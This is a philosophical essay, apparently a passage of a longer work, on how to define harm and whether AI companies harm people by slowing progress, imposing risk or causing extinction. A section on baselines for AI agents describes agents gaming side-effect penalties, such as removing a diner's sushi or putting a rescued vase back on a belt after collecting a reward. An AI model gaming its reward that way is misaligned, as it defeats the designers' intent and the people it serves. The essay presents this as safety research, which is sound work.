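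Unruh replies that Bob does suffer harm, because he is worse off than before he caught the cold, and that the heating makes this harm more severe by prolonging it. If the cold lowers his well-being by 10 points a day and lasts two days instead of one, the harm grows from 10 to 20. This reply works for Bob only because he used to be healthy. It also brings back the question of what would otherwise have happened, because the second day counts as additional harm only if Bob would have recovered by then without the heating.

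Judith Jarvis Thomson, another philosopher, suggests that Bob loses something he already had, namely a good chance of getting better. Rabenberg rejects this reply for three reasons:

- It would turn every prevented benefit into a harm.
- Someone whose life is already as good as possible has no chance of improvement, but lacks nothing. A chance of improvement therefore can't be part of wellbeing.
- People want good chances for the sake of what the chances lead to, whereas the parts of wellbeing are worth having for themselves.

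The last two reasons are strong if the account is about wellbeing alone. Perry, who writes about interests more broadly, can more easily treat a lost opportunity as a loss. He discusses a case by the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg in which a kidnapper stops a woman from entering a beauty pageant she would have won, along with a million dollars. Feinberg thinks she is no worse off than before the kidnapping. Perry answers that she had the option of entering and the kidnapper took it away. But Perry isn't sure she would have been harmed if the head of the pageant had cancelled it because of money troubles.

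A pause in AI research is more like the cancelled pageant than the kidnapping. A patient with an operation booked for tomorrow already has an option that somebody can take away, but nobody yet has the option of taking a drug that AI might discover in 2030. A general pause would also withhold that drug from everyone alike.

Perry tentatively suggests that someone whose recovery is blocked loses a natural potential. Bodies tend to heal when nothing interferes, so whoever stops the healing sets back something the patient already had. Perry says the same of a fetus that never develops two arms because of something done to its mother's body before she conceived. He admits that this idea is hard to limit, because one could describe almost any missed benefit as a lost potential. His suggestion therefore depends on what counts as natural, which he doesn't explain further. It fits a cold, which the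 body can heal on its own, better than a disease that only medicine can cure.

Rabenberg instead adds a clause to the historical account. A person also suffers harm if something prevents her from receiving a benefit in a respect in which she is badly off, and so leaves her badly off in that respect. This covers Bob and his cold, but not a case where a healthy man takes a pill that would give him a bodybuilder's physique and somebody stops it from working. Rabenberg thinks this man may have a complaint, but that his health has suffered no harm.

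This clause gives plausible verdicts in both cases, but the account is no longer purely historical. We have to know what benefit the person would have received, and we need a standard for being badly off that doesn't depend on her past. Under the clause, a pause in AI development would harm a cancer patient if it kept her from a drug that would have cured her, even though it would take away nothing she had. It would still not harm a healthy person who missed out on a sharper memory. Anyone who repairs the historical account in this way therefore has to accept part of Andreessen's complaint about slowing AI.

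### Losing something while life improves

People can also suffer harm while their lives are getting better. In one of Rabenberg's cases, a drug cures a patient's paralysed left hand but paralyses her right little finger. The drug has harmed her finger, even though she is much better off overall. Defenders of the historical account can agree, because they can compare each aspect of her condition before and after the drug. Perry thinks there is no good reason to believe that interests as different as health, privacy and property all reduce to a single one. If a rescuer has to break a drowning man's arm to save him, the broken arm is still a harm, though saving his life may justify it.

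This reply works only if the person gets worse in some respect. Suppose lead in the water slows a child's learning. She reads better every year and never loses a skill, but the lead clearly harms her. A defender of the historical account has to say that the lead sets back her natural potential to develop. In a similar case from Feinberg, a negligent doctor improves a patient's health, but by less than she should have. Perry says this doctor has only failed to benefit the patient, even though she had a duty to do more. That verdict is easier to accept than the same verdict about the lead, because the patient can still complain that the doctor broke her duty.

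Immerman raises the opposite problem. A distracted driver is about to hit a pedestrian, and a stranger pushes her out of the way. She falls and skins her knee. The push caused her to be worse off than she was a moment earlier, but Immerman denies that it harmed her all things considered. Zhou defends the causal version as an account of harm in some respect, and the skinned knee is a harm in that sense. But the case poses a difficulty for Zhou's further claim that one can easily build an account of overall harm from the causal version. The pedestrian was alive and unhurt before the push, so saving her life didn't raise her above her earlier level. A historical comparison therefore finds no benefit to outweigh the skinned knee, and it counts the push as a harm overall. To explain why she should thank the stranger, we have to mention the car that would have hit her.

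### Death

The worst thing an AI catastrophe could do to people is kill them, but the historical account has trouble counting death as a harm. The account compares a person's wellbeing after an event with their wellbeing before it. This works for someone with a broken arm, but if a dead person has no level of wellbeing, as Hanser holds, there is no later level to compare with the earlier one.

One answer is that the dead have a wellbeing of zero. Ben Bradley defends it by comparing two futures for a woman called Sue. In one, she dies on a certain day. In the other, she falls into a coma that day, with a wellbeing of zero, and dies ten years later. Bradley says Sue should be indifferent between them, and that the best explanation is that her wellbeing from that day on is the same in both. Rabenberg replies that neither future makes her life go better than the other, which explains her indifference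 without assigning the dead any level of wellbeing. But he adds that if Bradley is right, death is a historical worsening after all.

Even then, measuring the size of the harm is a problem. If two women, one twenty and the other ninety, both have a wellbeing of 70, each loses 70 points by dying. If we multiply by duration, as in Unruh's simple measure, both losses are infinite because neither woman ever recovers. To conclude that the younger woman's death is worse, we have to count only the years that each would otherwise have lived. A defender of the historical account could accept this and separate whether death harms someone from how much it harms them, as Perry does for burned houses. Each woman would be harmed because her wellbeing falls from 70 to zero, and the size of her loss would depend on the years she would otherwise have had.

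Another answer is that the harm occurs before death. Unruh (2024), in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, draws on Thomson's idea that a person's prospects affect how well off she is now. A flourishing life that is about to end is then worse than one that will continue, so the victim becomes worse off while she is still alive. Rabenberg's objections to counting prospects as wellbeing apply here too. Other philosophers argue that the victim is worse off now because one of her desires will go unfulfilled, as when a woman wants to write a novel at forty but will die at thirty-five. Rabenberg objects that, on this view, death could not harm an infant who has no desires about the future.

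Hanser suggests that death is the loss of vital powers. Rabenberg thinks this misuses the word "loss", because a person who loses a bicycle goes on without it, but nobody goes on without her life. Hanser and Thomson both allow that death may be a special case. Unruh mentions another possibility, from Elizabeth Harman, that death is a bad thing to undergo and so needs no comparison to count as a harm.

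Finally, a defender of the historical account can concede that death isn't strictly a harm. Unruh suggests that death prevents the benefits of a longer life, much as a thief who intercepts a birthday parcel prevents its recipient from enjoying a gift he never had. On this view, people call killing a harm partly because it is a grave wrong and partly because they think of the victim's future as already hers. Rabenberg also notes that death can be very bad for someone without harming her.

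Conceding that extinction only prevents benefits would seriously weaken the position of critics of AI companies. They could no longer use the historical account to distinguish an AI system that killed everyone from a pause that delayed a cure, since both would prevent benefits. They would have to argue instead that people have a right to go on living and no comparable right to a cure that nobody has invented. The simplest way to count extinction as a harm on the historical account is to assign the dead a wellbeing of zero, although measuring the loss still requires a counterfactual.

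### Baselines for AI agents

Computer scientists met similar problems when they tried to build AI agents that pursue a goal without causing needless damage. A common approach is to penalise the agent for changing its surroundings, so the designer has to choose a baseline to compare those surroundings with. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind tested several baselines in small simulated worlds.

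An AI agent penalized for any change from the starting state has a reason to prevent every change, including changes that other people want. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a waiting diner, and the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the sushi away. The simple historical account has a similar fault, because it blames a doctor for a decline that the patient's disease caused.

The inaction baseline compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. It gives the agent no reason to interfere with the diner, but it creates a different problem. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an unbroken vase counts as a side effect. The agent can avoid that side effect by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

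One remedy, which Alexander Turner and colleagues also used in work from the same period, was to reset the comparison at every step, so that the agent's next action is compared with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the agent has saved the vase, it gains nothing by putting it back. But resetting also removes a reason to repair damage already under way. If the agent has opened a door and wind is blowing towards a vase, the comparison now assumes the door stays open, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding agents for keeping future tasks possible, with a baseline policy to stop them from interfering with changes they hadn't caused.

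More recent definitions of harm, such as that of Beckers and colleagues, leave the choice of baseline to designers. If a designer sets the default level of wellbeing at the person's starting level, the definition comes close to the causal historical account.

### When was "before"?

The complaint that AI companies have put people in danger fits the causal historical account well. A generation ago, nobody's life was at risk from superintelligence because no company was close to building it. If facing such a threat makes people worse off, then those who created the threat have made people worse off than they were before.

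The historical account requires a date for "before," such as the founding of OpenAI in 2015, the release of ChatGPT in 2022, or the start of OpenAI's training run in late August 2026. By that August, people were already living with whatever danger the industry had created, so with the last date as the baseline, only additional danger from the new run would count as harm.

Unruh argues that the right starting point for comparison depends on the case. In one example, Cesar has a wellbeing of 0, and a pill raises it to 10 for a while before it settles at 1. The sensible comparison is with his level before he took the pill, not with the peak, because the pill caused the rise and then merely wore off. If a second ingredient in the pill had pulled him down from 10, that ingredient would have harmed him.

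Suppose that AI tools raise a worker's wellbeing from 70 to 80, and that an AI system then takes her job, which lowers her wellbeing to 72. On Unruh's reasoning, she has suffered a harm of 8 points because AI caused the fall, as the second ingredient did. This is so even though AI has left her 2 points better off than she was before it existed.

Small steps cause a further problem. Suppose that twenty model releases each lower a person's wellbeing by half a point, and that a loss of less than one point is too slight to count as harm. No single release then harms her, although together they lower her wellbeing by 10 points. Treating the whole series as one event avoids this problem, and Feinberg's definition of an act, which Perry discusses, is wide enough to include extended sequences of activity. This is easy enough when one company makes all twenty releases, but if twenty companies make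 one each, no single company carried out the series that harms her.

A baseline set at a fixed date doesn't work for people born after that date. Unruh abandons the purely historical account of harm because of a patient born with a painful condition, who has never been better off and so has lost nothing. Likewise, a child born in 2026 has never lived without the threat from AI. If the threat lasts for a century without getting worse, it will have left hardly anyone then alive worse off than they were before.

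## Can harm be judged by what people are owed, or without any comparison?

A child born into a world already threatened by AI has lost no earlier safety, but one can still say that other people owed her a safer world. This compares her condition with a moralised baseline, the condition a person is entitled to regardless of what was or would have been. The philosopher Joseph Raz defended such a baseline in *The Morality of Freedom*. Tahzib's *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* explains that Raz thought we harm someone whenever we fail in a duty to him, including a duty to improve his situation. An omission can therefore harm a man by leaving him worse off "than he should then be", even if he is no worse off than before.

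This baseline gives good answers in several cases that are difficult for the other accounts. Batman owed Robin no golf clubs, so he does no harm by keeping them. The hitman had a duty not to shoot Paul, so he harms Paul by shooting him, even though Rivaille was waiting to do the same. Feinberg's negligent doctor also harms her patient by helping him less than she should, a conclusion Perry had to deny.

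But each answer depends on what people owe each other, which is often disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* gives the example of someone at sea. Throwing her overboard would violate her rights, but it is less clear that refusing her an easy rescue would. In the same way, a pause in AI research harms the patients who die waiting for a cure only if somebody owed them the research.

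### Losing what one should never have had

Suppose a man willingly pays reparations for a past injustice that enriched him. He would have more money if he had not paid, so on the counterfactual account he harms himself by paying. In *Willingly Making Reparations, Loss of Unjust Advantage, and Counterfactual Comparative Harm*, Gillham finds this unattractive and argues that losing an unjust advantage is not a harm. A moralised baseline explains why, since the man was never entitled to the money.

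Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, has a similar worry about taxing the rich to make society more equal. If every loss is a harm, and harms need special justification, then redistribution needs special justification even when the rich did nothing to deserve their wealth. Rabenberg accepts that redistribution harms people but says the harm may be justified.

Shiffrin rejects a moralised baseline as a solution to this problem because it would make deserved harm impossible. A guilty man's prison sentence is surely bad for him, and most people want a good reason for imposing it even if he deserves it. The same thought counts against Gillham. If a court made an AI company delete a model trained on stolen data, it would be more natural to say that the shareholders had suffered a loss they couldn't complain about than that they had suffered no loss.

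### What people expect and what they are entitled to

In a 1969 article on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick showed how far the usual course of events can differ from the morally required one. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if he doesn't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make him better off if he does, so we need a baseline to tell them apart. In an example that Kiener's *Coercion* calls canonical, a slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating or owning him.

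Nozick's solution was to use whichever course of events the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the owner is threatening him. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses this alongside Nozick's case of a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 but now also demands an unpleasant task. We may suppose that the dealer morally should supply no drugs. But the addict prefers his usual deal, so Nozick uses that deal as the baseline and counts the new demand as a threat.

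Suppose an AI company has been exposing the public to some danger and proposes to reduce it if the government drops a planned tax. People who are used to the danger may see this as an offer. If they were entitled to safety all along, the company is demanding something in return for what it already owed them. Nozick's rule doesn't settle the matter, because the millions of people affected have different preferences. Some would rather have no frontier AI, while others would accept the danger to have the technology.

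### Petersen's objection

John Stuart Mill's harm principle holds that the state may restrict someone's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Taken literally, this would allow the state to stop a shopkeeper from winning customers from a rival, since that makes the rival worse off. Holtug (2002) argues in *The harm principle* that no definition of harm in terms of welfare makes the principle plausible. Its defenders therefore often count only wrongful harms. In *Harm and Criminalization*, Petersen objects that this makes the concept of harm redundant, because we need a moral theory to decide which harms are wrongful, and we can then use that theory to decide what to criminalise without a harm principle.

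Zimmerman makes much the same complaint about coercion. People argue over whether employers coerce poor workers because they think coercion would count against the employers. If we had to decide whether the wage bargain was just before we could call it coercive, we would gain nothing by calling it coercive. Zimmerman also quotes John Harris on a drunk who falls face down in a puddle while a bystander does nothing. Harris says the bystander had a duty to save the drunk because the drunk would otherwise die, and that this duty isn't what makes the death a result of the bystander's inaction.

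Tahzib agrees that moralised harm is close to redundant, and shows how easily others can use Raz's argument. A supporter of seatbelt laws can say that the government owes people protection from their own carelessness, and so harms them by not passing such laws. An inquisitor could say the same about protection from damnation. Tahzib excludes the inquisitor by requiring the underlying moral theory to be at least minimally plausible, but the theories on both sides of the AI dispute would meet that requirement. A critic can say that companies owe everyone protection from dangerous machines, and Andreessen can say that society owes the sick the fastest possible progress. Neither would have to argue for the duty before accusing the other of harming people.

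The objection succeeds against Raz's definition. If releasing a model is wrong because it harms people, and harms them because they had a right that nobody release it, then the right alone explains why the release is wrong. The objection is less damaging to Feinberg, who defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. He used fifteen maxims to help decide which setbacks count, such as that a setback someone has consented to is not a harm, but the setback itself still matters. A burglar who looks round a house and leaves has wronged the owner, but he owes her more if he also damages her health by taking her heart medicine.

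A complete moral theory would take her health into account, as Petersen could reply, but anyone applying it would need a baseline that isn't moralised to tell that her health was worse. Judgements about what people are owed can therefore supplement the other accounts of harm but can't replace them.

### Harm without comparison

On a non-comparative account, an event harms a person if it causes her to be in a bad state, regardless of how that state compares with any other. Shiffrin arrives at such an account by asking why harms matter more than benefits, which is hard to explain if a harm is just a move down a scale and a benefit a move up. For example, a rescuer may injure someone to save her from a worse injury, but a surgeon may not break a healthy patient's arm without her consent to give her some great benefit. Shiffrin thinks the patient can demand compensation for the arm even if she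 is glad of the benefit afterwards, whereas the rescued person cannot demand it for her injury.

Shiffrin proposes that a harm is a condition so foreign to a person that it clashes seriously with her will or cuts her off from it. Pain intrudes on her mind, a disability may stop her from doing what she wants, and death ends her ability to want or do anything. On this view, a billionaire who loses $1,000 suffers no harm. The view also handles preemption, because killing an innocent person harms her even if someone else would have killed her a moment later.

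She also counts illnesses as harms, even natural and common ones. Curing cancer therefore has the kind of urgency that supporters of AI claim for it, but promising people a mere benefit, such as a sharper memory, would not justify a company in endangering their lives.

Rabenberg doubts that harm has much to do with the will, because he is sure that people can harm mice but doubts that mice have wills. Shiffrin answers that she wants to explain the kind of harm that matters most in moral theory, and that injuries to plants and insects are harms only in an extended sense. Rabenberg finds this unconvincing because killing and maiming are as central to morality as anything, and they happen to animals too. He also imagines breaking your arm while you are unconscious and then restoring it. This harms you, although it doesn't involve your will. The reply that you would have objected if you had been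 awake doesn't cover a man so depressed that he wants nothing, who is still harmed if someone breaks his arm.

Rabenberg also argues that a clash with someone's will isn't enough for harm, since a parent can order a child to stop playing in the mud without harming her. This objection is weaker, because Shiffrin requires a serious clash and says that many of our preferences can go unmet without harm.

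One could drop the will and say that a person suffers harm whenever her health, her friendships or some other part of her wellbeing falls below an acceptable level. This covers the mouse and the depressed man, but not a genius whom a brain injury leaves with average intelligence, because average intelligence isn't a bad state. It also counts some benefits as harms. In another of Rabenberg's cases, someone has lost an arm and a magician gives her a new one that hurts when she raises it. The magician has put her in a bad state but has clearly helped her. Elizabeth Harman would say of some such cases that the benefactor only prevents a worse state, but the magician did cause her to have a faulty arm. Rabenberg concludes that to tell whether someone has suffered harm, we need to know something about how she came to be in her present state, as well as what that state is.

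### People who would not otherwise exist

The non-comparative account is more attractive when we think about people who aren't born yet. McMahan, in *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, points out that if a couple had conceived at a different time, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child. Any large policy affects when people conceive, and therefore who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* makes this point about climate policy, and it applies equally to AI, which will change where people work and whom they meet. Most of the people alive in 2100 would probably never have existed if AI development had stopped in 2026. If their lives are worth living, they can hardly say they would have been better off if it had stopped.

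Parfit (1982), in *Future generations*, argues that a risky long-term policy doesn't harm the people who owe their existence to it, as long as their lives are worth living. Such a policy can still seem wrong, and this is known as the non-identity problem. Parfit therefore rejects the view that an act is wrong only if it is worse for someone in particular.

Suppose AI companies' decisions in the 2020s lead both to a woman's birth in 2070 and to an accident that disables her at thirty. On the counterfactual account, the accident harms her because she would otherwise have stayed healthy, but the decisions don't, because she would never have existed without them. On the causal historical account, the decisions can harm her too, because they caused her to become worse off than she was before the accident. Hanser similarly explains in *Harming and Procreating* how people who choose a risky energy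 policy can harm those whom it later exposes to radiation.

If the accident had instead left her disabled from birth, she would not be harmed on the historical account. On a non-comparative account, her disability is still a harm if it is a bad state. Unruh combines the two accounts, so a person can be harmed either by becoming worse off than before or by being badly off. With a moralised baseline, we would have to decide whether the companies could owe her a safer world in which she would not have existed.

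In *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, Gardner still judges harm by comparison but changes what we compare. In one case, Alice takes a drug during pregnancy that gives her son Alex poor health. In another, Barbara screens embryos and picks one with a gene that causes equally poor health. That embryo becomes her son Billy. Alex would have been healthy if Alice hadn't taken the drug, but Billy would not exist if Barbara had chosen differently.

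Gardner suggests that we should imagine away Billy's poor health rather than Barbara's choice. On this account, an event harms a person if it causes a state that meets two conditions:

- it is the kind of state that can be good or bad in itself for her;
- if she existed and were not in that state, she would be better off in some respect.

If Billy existed without his poor health, it would be because doctors had cured him, and he would be better off. His poor health is therefore a harm, and Barbara caused it. Gardner says we reason the same way about cystic fibrosis when we compare a patient's life with her life without the disease and ignore that she could not have been conceived without the gene. The same comparison gives the right answer about the magician, because without the faulty arm his patient would have no arm. On Gardner's account, AI companies can harm people who would not have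 existed without those companies.

The difficulty is that this view counts almost any missing advantage as a harm. I would be better off if I could move things with my mind, so my inability to do so is a harm. Gardner accepts this but adds that the more "inevitable" a harm is, the weaker the reason against causing it. A harm is more inevitable the more different the world would have to be for it to be absent. Billy could be healthy only in a world with better medicine, so the objection to Barbara's choice is weaker than the objection to Alice's. By the same reasoning, people alive today have a stronger complaint against AI companies than people whose existence depends on AI.

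But this way of measuring inevitability doesn't work well for large disasters. A world where humanity survived would be enormously different from one where AI had killed everyone, so extinction would count as highly inevitable even if one company could easily have prevented it. Gardner's principle would need to measure only how much had to change beforehand to prevent the disaster.

### Different baselines for different purposes

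Perhaps no single baseline works in every case. Harm to children gives a good reason to think so, because children change quickly and depend on others. If a four-year-old is neglected, a historical comparison can miss the harm because, like the child slowed by lead, she is still learning and may be more capable than she was before. A counterfactual comparison misses it if her only alternative was a worse home. Comparing her care with what her parents owe her works better, but if they are ill and do everything they can, she may still go hungry without anyone failing in a duty. Asking whether her basic interests are met to an acceptable level would identify her hunger as a harm, but would miss the harm to a flourishing child who loses a great deal and still has enough.

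A court considering whether to move a child needs to know how she would fare elsewhere, while a doctor looking for signs of injury needs to know how she was last month. They can use different baselines without contradicting each other. Kiener reports that some theorists take a similar view of coercion. They deny that one concept of coercion can be used to judge both whether a threat wrongfully interferes with someone and whether it excuses what he does in response. For example, a threat to break someone's window may be serious enough to count as wrongful interference, but it doesn't excuse him if he kills somebody to save the window.

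This pluralism makes it easy to choose whichever baseline gives the answer one wants, so people need to say what they want to find out before they choose. Suppose AI development puts a woman in danger and she has no say in it. If she wants to know whether her life has got worse, her lack of a say matters only if having one is part of her wellbeing or would have changed what happened. If she wants to know whether the companies have treated her as they should, it may matter even if AI never injures her, provided they owed her a say. On Shiffrin's account, her lack of a say matters if living with a danger that other people chose for her makes her life seriously foreign to her will. That could be true if she dreads AI and can't escape it, but it probably isn't true of a neighbour who would have voted against AI development but seldom thinks about it.

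## Is being exposed to a risk of catastrophe itself a harm?

If AI companies endanger the life of someone who seldom thinks about AI, and she lives to old age without any AI system injuring her, it isn't obvious whether they harmed her. Philosophers developed the historical and counterfactual accounts of harm with outcomes in mind, such as broken legs and burned houses, but AI developers have so far mostly imposed risk on people.

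Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, describes a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate. She points the gun and pulls the trigger, no bullet comes out, and she never does it again. If the housemate finds out, she may be frightened or move away. These would be harms, but they would result from learning about the risk, so they don't tell us whether the risk itself harmed her. Philosophers call a risk pure when it comes to nothing and the person exposed to it never knows. If the housemate never finds out, she is no worse off than she was before, and no worse off than if the game had never happened. The game therefore didn't harm her on either the historical or the counterfactual account, unless being safe is itself part of wellbeing.

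### Two measures of added risk

If exposure to risk does harm people, we need a baseline to measure how much. Suppose the race between AI companies, and nothing else, has raised a woman's chance of dying within ten years from 5% to 8%. If one company stopped, her chance would be 7.9%, because the others would carry on.

| Measure | Calculation | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now minus risk before (historical) | 8% − 5% | 3 percentage points |
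| Risk now minus risk otherwise (counterfactual) | 8% − 7.9% | 0.1 percentage points |

Among 1,000 people in her position, we would expect 30 more deaths than before the race, but only one more than if this company stopped. Both figures are correct. The race as a whole has raised her risk by 3 percentage points, and this company adds 0.1 points by staying in it. If stopping every company would return her risk to 5%, the historical and counterfactual baselines give the same result for the industry as a whole and differ only for individual companies.

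American courts already use the counterfactual measure in some medical cases. *Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman 2026) explains the "loss of chance" rule, which 24 states have adopted in some form. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of dying, a doctor's negligence raises it to 100%, and he dies. His family can't show that he would probably have lived with proper care, so under the ordinary rule they receive nothing. Under the loss-of-chance rule, if the court values his life at $1 million, they receive $400,000 for the 40 percentage points of risk the doctor added.

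Pressman wants courts to extend this approach beyond medicine. In one case, a contraceptive device raised a woman's risk of pelvic disease from 3% to between 3.9% and 5.7%. She developed the disease and received nothing, but under this proposal she would be compensated for a share of her loss. Similarly, if the woman in the table died, one company would be liable for an eightieth of the loss (0.1 of her 8 points). But patients can claim for a lost chance only once the injury has happened, so the rule doesn't settle whether a raised risk harms someone who escapes injury.

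### The case for counting risk as a harm

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that exposing someone to a risk of harm is itself a harm. People have a legitimate interest in avoiding risks they don't want, and anyone who imposes such a risk on them damages that interest and lowers their welfare. People also prefer to have chances of benefit and to avoid chances of harm. If satisfying someone's preferences benefits her and thwarting them harms her, then putting her at risk harms her even if the risked outcome never happens.

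Perry objects that people can prefer almost anything, including danger. Bowen finds this unpersuasive because anyone who thinks wellbeing depends on desires already accepts that different things are bad for different people. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek objects that someone with full information would know whether she was going to be injured, so she would have no preferences about risk, only about injury. Bowen replies that she could know everything relevant beforehand, such as how often an allergy causes a reaction, without knowing whether it will cause one this time.

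Bowen's own objection is that we want to avoid risk only because we want to avoid injury. If Dan wants snow so that he can ski, and it snows but he never goes skiing, the snow hasn't benefited him. Similarly, if someone wants to be safe only to avoid getting hurt, and she doesn't get hurt, then frustrating her wish for safety hasn't made her life worse. Some people may want safety for its own sake, but it would be odd if the game of roulette harmed only the sleepers who did.

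Perry reaches a similar conclusion from his distinction between core interests, such as health, and interests that matter only because they protect the core ones. A person's interest in not being put at risk is protective. Exposing someone to risk sets back that interest and may be wrong, but Perry denies that the setback is a harm. Rabenberg's objection to counting a chance of recovery as part of wellbeing also applies here, since people want good chances for what they may lead to.

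Oberdiek instead argues that risk harms people by reducing their autonomy. Following Raz, he holds that people need enough worthwhile options to direct their own lives. If someone lays a trap on a path, walkers lose the option of using that path safely, even if they all happen to go another way and never hear about the trap. Imposing a risk removes safe options in the same way. Seth Lazar similarly argues that the more a person depends on luck, the less control she has over her life.

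A 2013 review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship website, objects that risk "limits" options only metaphorically. Bowen adds that the theory doesn't cover babies, who have no autonomy to lose, although playing Russian roulette on a baby is plainly as bad as playing it on an adult. The theory also doesn't easily explain the case of the sleeping housemate, who wasn't choosing anything when the trigger clicked.

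The risk of an AI catastrophe is hard to fit into Oberdiek's account. A trap makes one path worse than the others, so a walker who knows about it can avoid it. If AI might kill everyone, every option a person has carries the same danger, whether she moves to the country or changes her job. One could conclude that she has lost all her safe options, which would be the most extreme form of the loss Oberdiek describes. But one could also say that she can still do everything she could do before, and that her options are no better or worse relative to one another. Her loss seems to be a shorter life expectancy rather than less choice.

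Adriana Placani argues instead that deliberately putting people at risk without their consent harms their dignity. Bowen thinks this gets the explanation backwards, since exposing people to danger is disrespectful only because we already have a duty not to do it.

### When the danger becomes real

Bowen also argues against every view on which risk is a harm. Suppose one man has a 50% chance of an electric shock and another has a 25% chance, and both get the shock. Most people would say the two men have suffered equally. But if the shock is a harm of 100 and each man's risk was a further harm in proportion to its size (50 and 25), the totals are 150 and 125.

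Finkelstein answers that the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, so each man's total is 100. Bowen replies that the same shock would then have to make the first man worse off by 50 and the second by 75, and there seems to be no reason for it to harm them by different amounts.

Finkelstein's idea looks less strange if we think of share prices. When a firm is likely to go bankrupt, its shares may drop from 100 to 50, and the bankruptcy then takes away only the remaining 50. If the collapse surprises everyone, shareholders lose the same 100, but all at once. If the firm recovers, so does the price, and a shareholder who never noticed the crisis has lost nothing. That suggests risk is at most a temporary harm to someone who comes through it unhurt. It can still have lasting effects on people who act on it, such as a shareholder who sold at 50 or a couple who decided against having children because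 they feared AI. These effects don't come from pure risk, because these people knew about the danger.

### Chance and evidence

"Risk" can mean an objective chance or an evidential probability. An objective chance is a feature of the world, often understood as how frequently something happens over many trials, like the proportion of coin tosses that land tails. An evidential probability is how strongly the available evidence supports a prediction. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), argues that neither kind of risk is itself a harm.

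In one of Rowe's cases, Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam, who hasn't noticed her. She thinks she has loaded one bullet, but it is a blank. On her evidence, Adam has a one-in-six chance of being shot, while his objective chance is zero. Beth behaves terribly, but the one-in-six risk exists only in her mind, and her state of mind can't by itself set back Adam's interests.

In another case, Beth connects a loaded gun to a lottery machine that will fire it if ball 13 is drawn from twenty balls. Here the chance is objective. Rowe imagines a perfect predictor who knows that ball 13 won't be drawn. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew of this prediction would pay nothing to switch off the machine, so Rowe concludes that the chance itself does nothing to Adam. This assumes that earlier causes already determine which ball will be drawn. If they don't, nobody could make the prediction, and the guardian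 would pay a great deal. But she would be paying to prevent Adam's death, which doesn't show that the chance is bad for him if he lives.

The first nuclear test, in July 1945, shows how much the two kinds of risk can differ. Physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström (2025) recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that three of them studied the problem and thought this very unlikely, but they wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". We now know that ignition was impossible, so the objective chance was zero and the test exposed nobody to that danger. But on the evidence available at the time, the physicists took a small risk with everyone's life by going ahead.

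How developers train an AI system may settle, before its release, whether it would turn against people. If so, the objective chance that it would could be close to zero or close to one, and an estimate such as 8% would mostly reflect our ignorance. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can measure the chance from past frequencies either. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts can't even list all the events they would need to assign probabilities to, because they haven't anticipated many of them.

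The choice between objective chances and evidence affects both measures of added risk. If only objective chances count, nobody can currently say whether AI companies have put people at more risk, let alone whether the increase is 3 points or 0.1. If evidence counts, the woman's risk might rise from 5% to 8% only because researchers discovered a danger that had been there all along, and the historical measure would wrongly count that increase as something the companies had done to her. A company could also keep its measured risk low by not looking for problems.

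Oberdiek's version avoids that last difficulty because he judges risk by the evidence a reasonable person would use, and a reasonable person would test a powerful system for dangers before releasing it. But reasonable people who have seen much the same evidence about AI still disagree greatly about the risk. The typical answer in the 2022 survey of researchers was 5%, while Irving's estimate is about 50%.

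### Expected deaths and repeated risks

Even a tiny probability of extinction affects a great many people. Häggström calculates that if releasing a model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, it would kill 8,000 people on average:

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

By the same arithmetic, if everyone faced the 0.1 percentage points of risk that one company adds in the table, that company would account for eight million expected deaths. A company therefore can't show that its contribution is negligible just by pointing out that the percentage is small. Häggström thinks such calculations deserve serious weight but doesn't treat them as decisive. Multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes leads to well-known puzzles, such as Pascal's argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

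Two risks with the same expected deaths can also differ in how likely they are to kill anyone. If a pollutant gave each of eight billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of fatal cancer, about 8,000 of them would die, and the polluter would have harmed them even if nobody could identify them. A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction has the same expected deaths, but almost certainly nobody would die, and otherwise everyone would. The polluter has victims whether or not risk itself is a harm, but an AI company that imposes the extinction risk and is lucky has victims only if it is.

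People who accept that AI carries some risk of extinction still have to decide how much is too much. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction a person would accept their "Faust parameter". According to Häggström, Aaronson set his own at 2% in *Should GPT exist?* (2023), meaning that he wouldn't consider a risk below that reason enough to halt AI development. He argues that many other things threaten humanity, and that AI might save us from them.

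This is counterfactual reasoning, because it compares a future with AI to a future without AI that is also dangerous. Suppose other threats have a 6% chance of ending humanity this century, and that AI would halve this to 3% while adding a 2% risk of its own. The total would fall from 6% to about 5%, so on the counterfactual measure AI would make people safer. Someone who looks only at the new danger would still count 2 points that nobody faced before. Häggström gives no figure of his own, but thinks the acceptable level is far below the present risk, which he puts above 10%. (Whether AI's other benefits could justify more risk is a further matter.)

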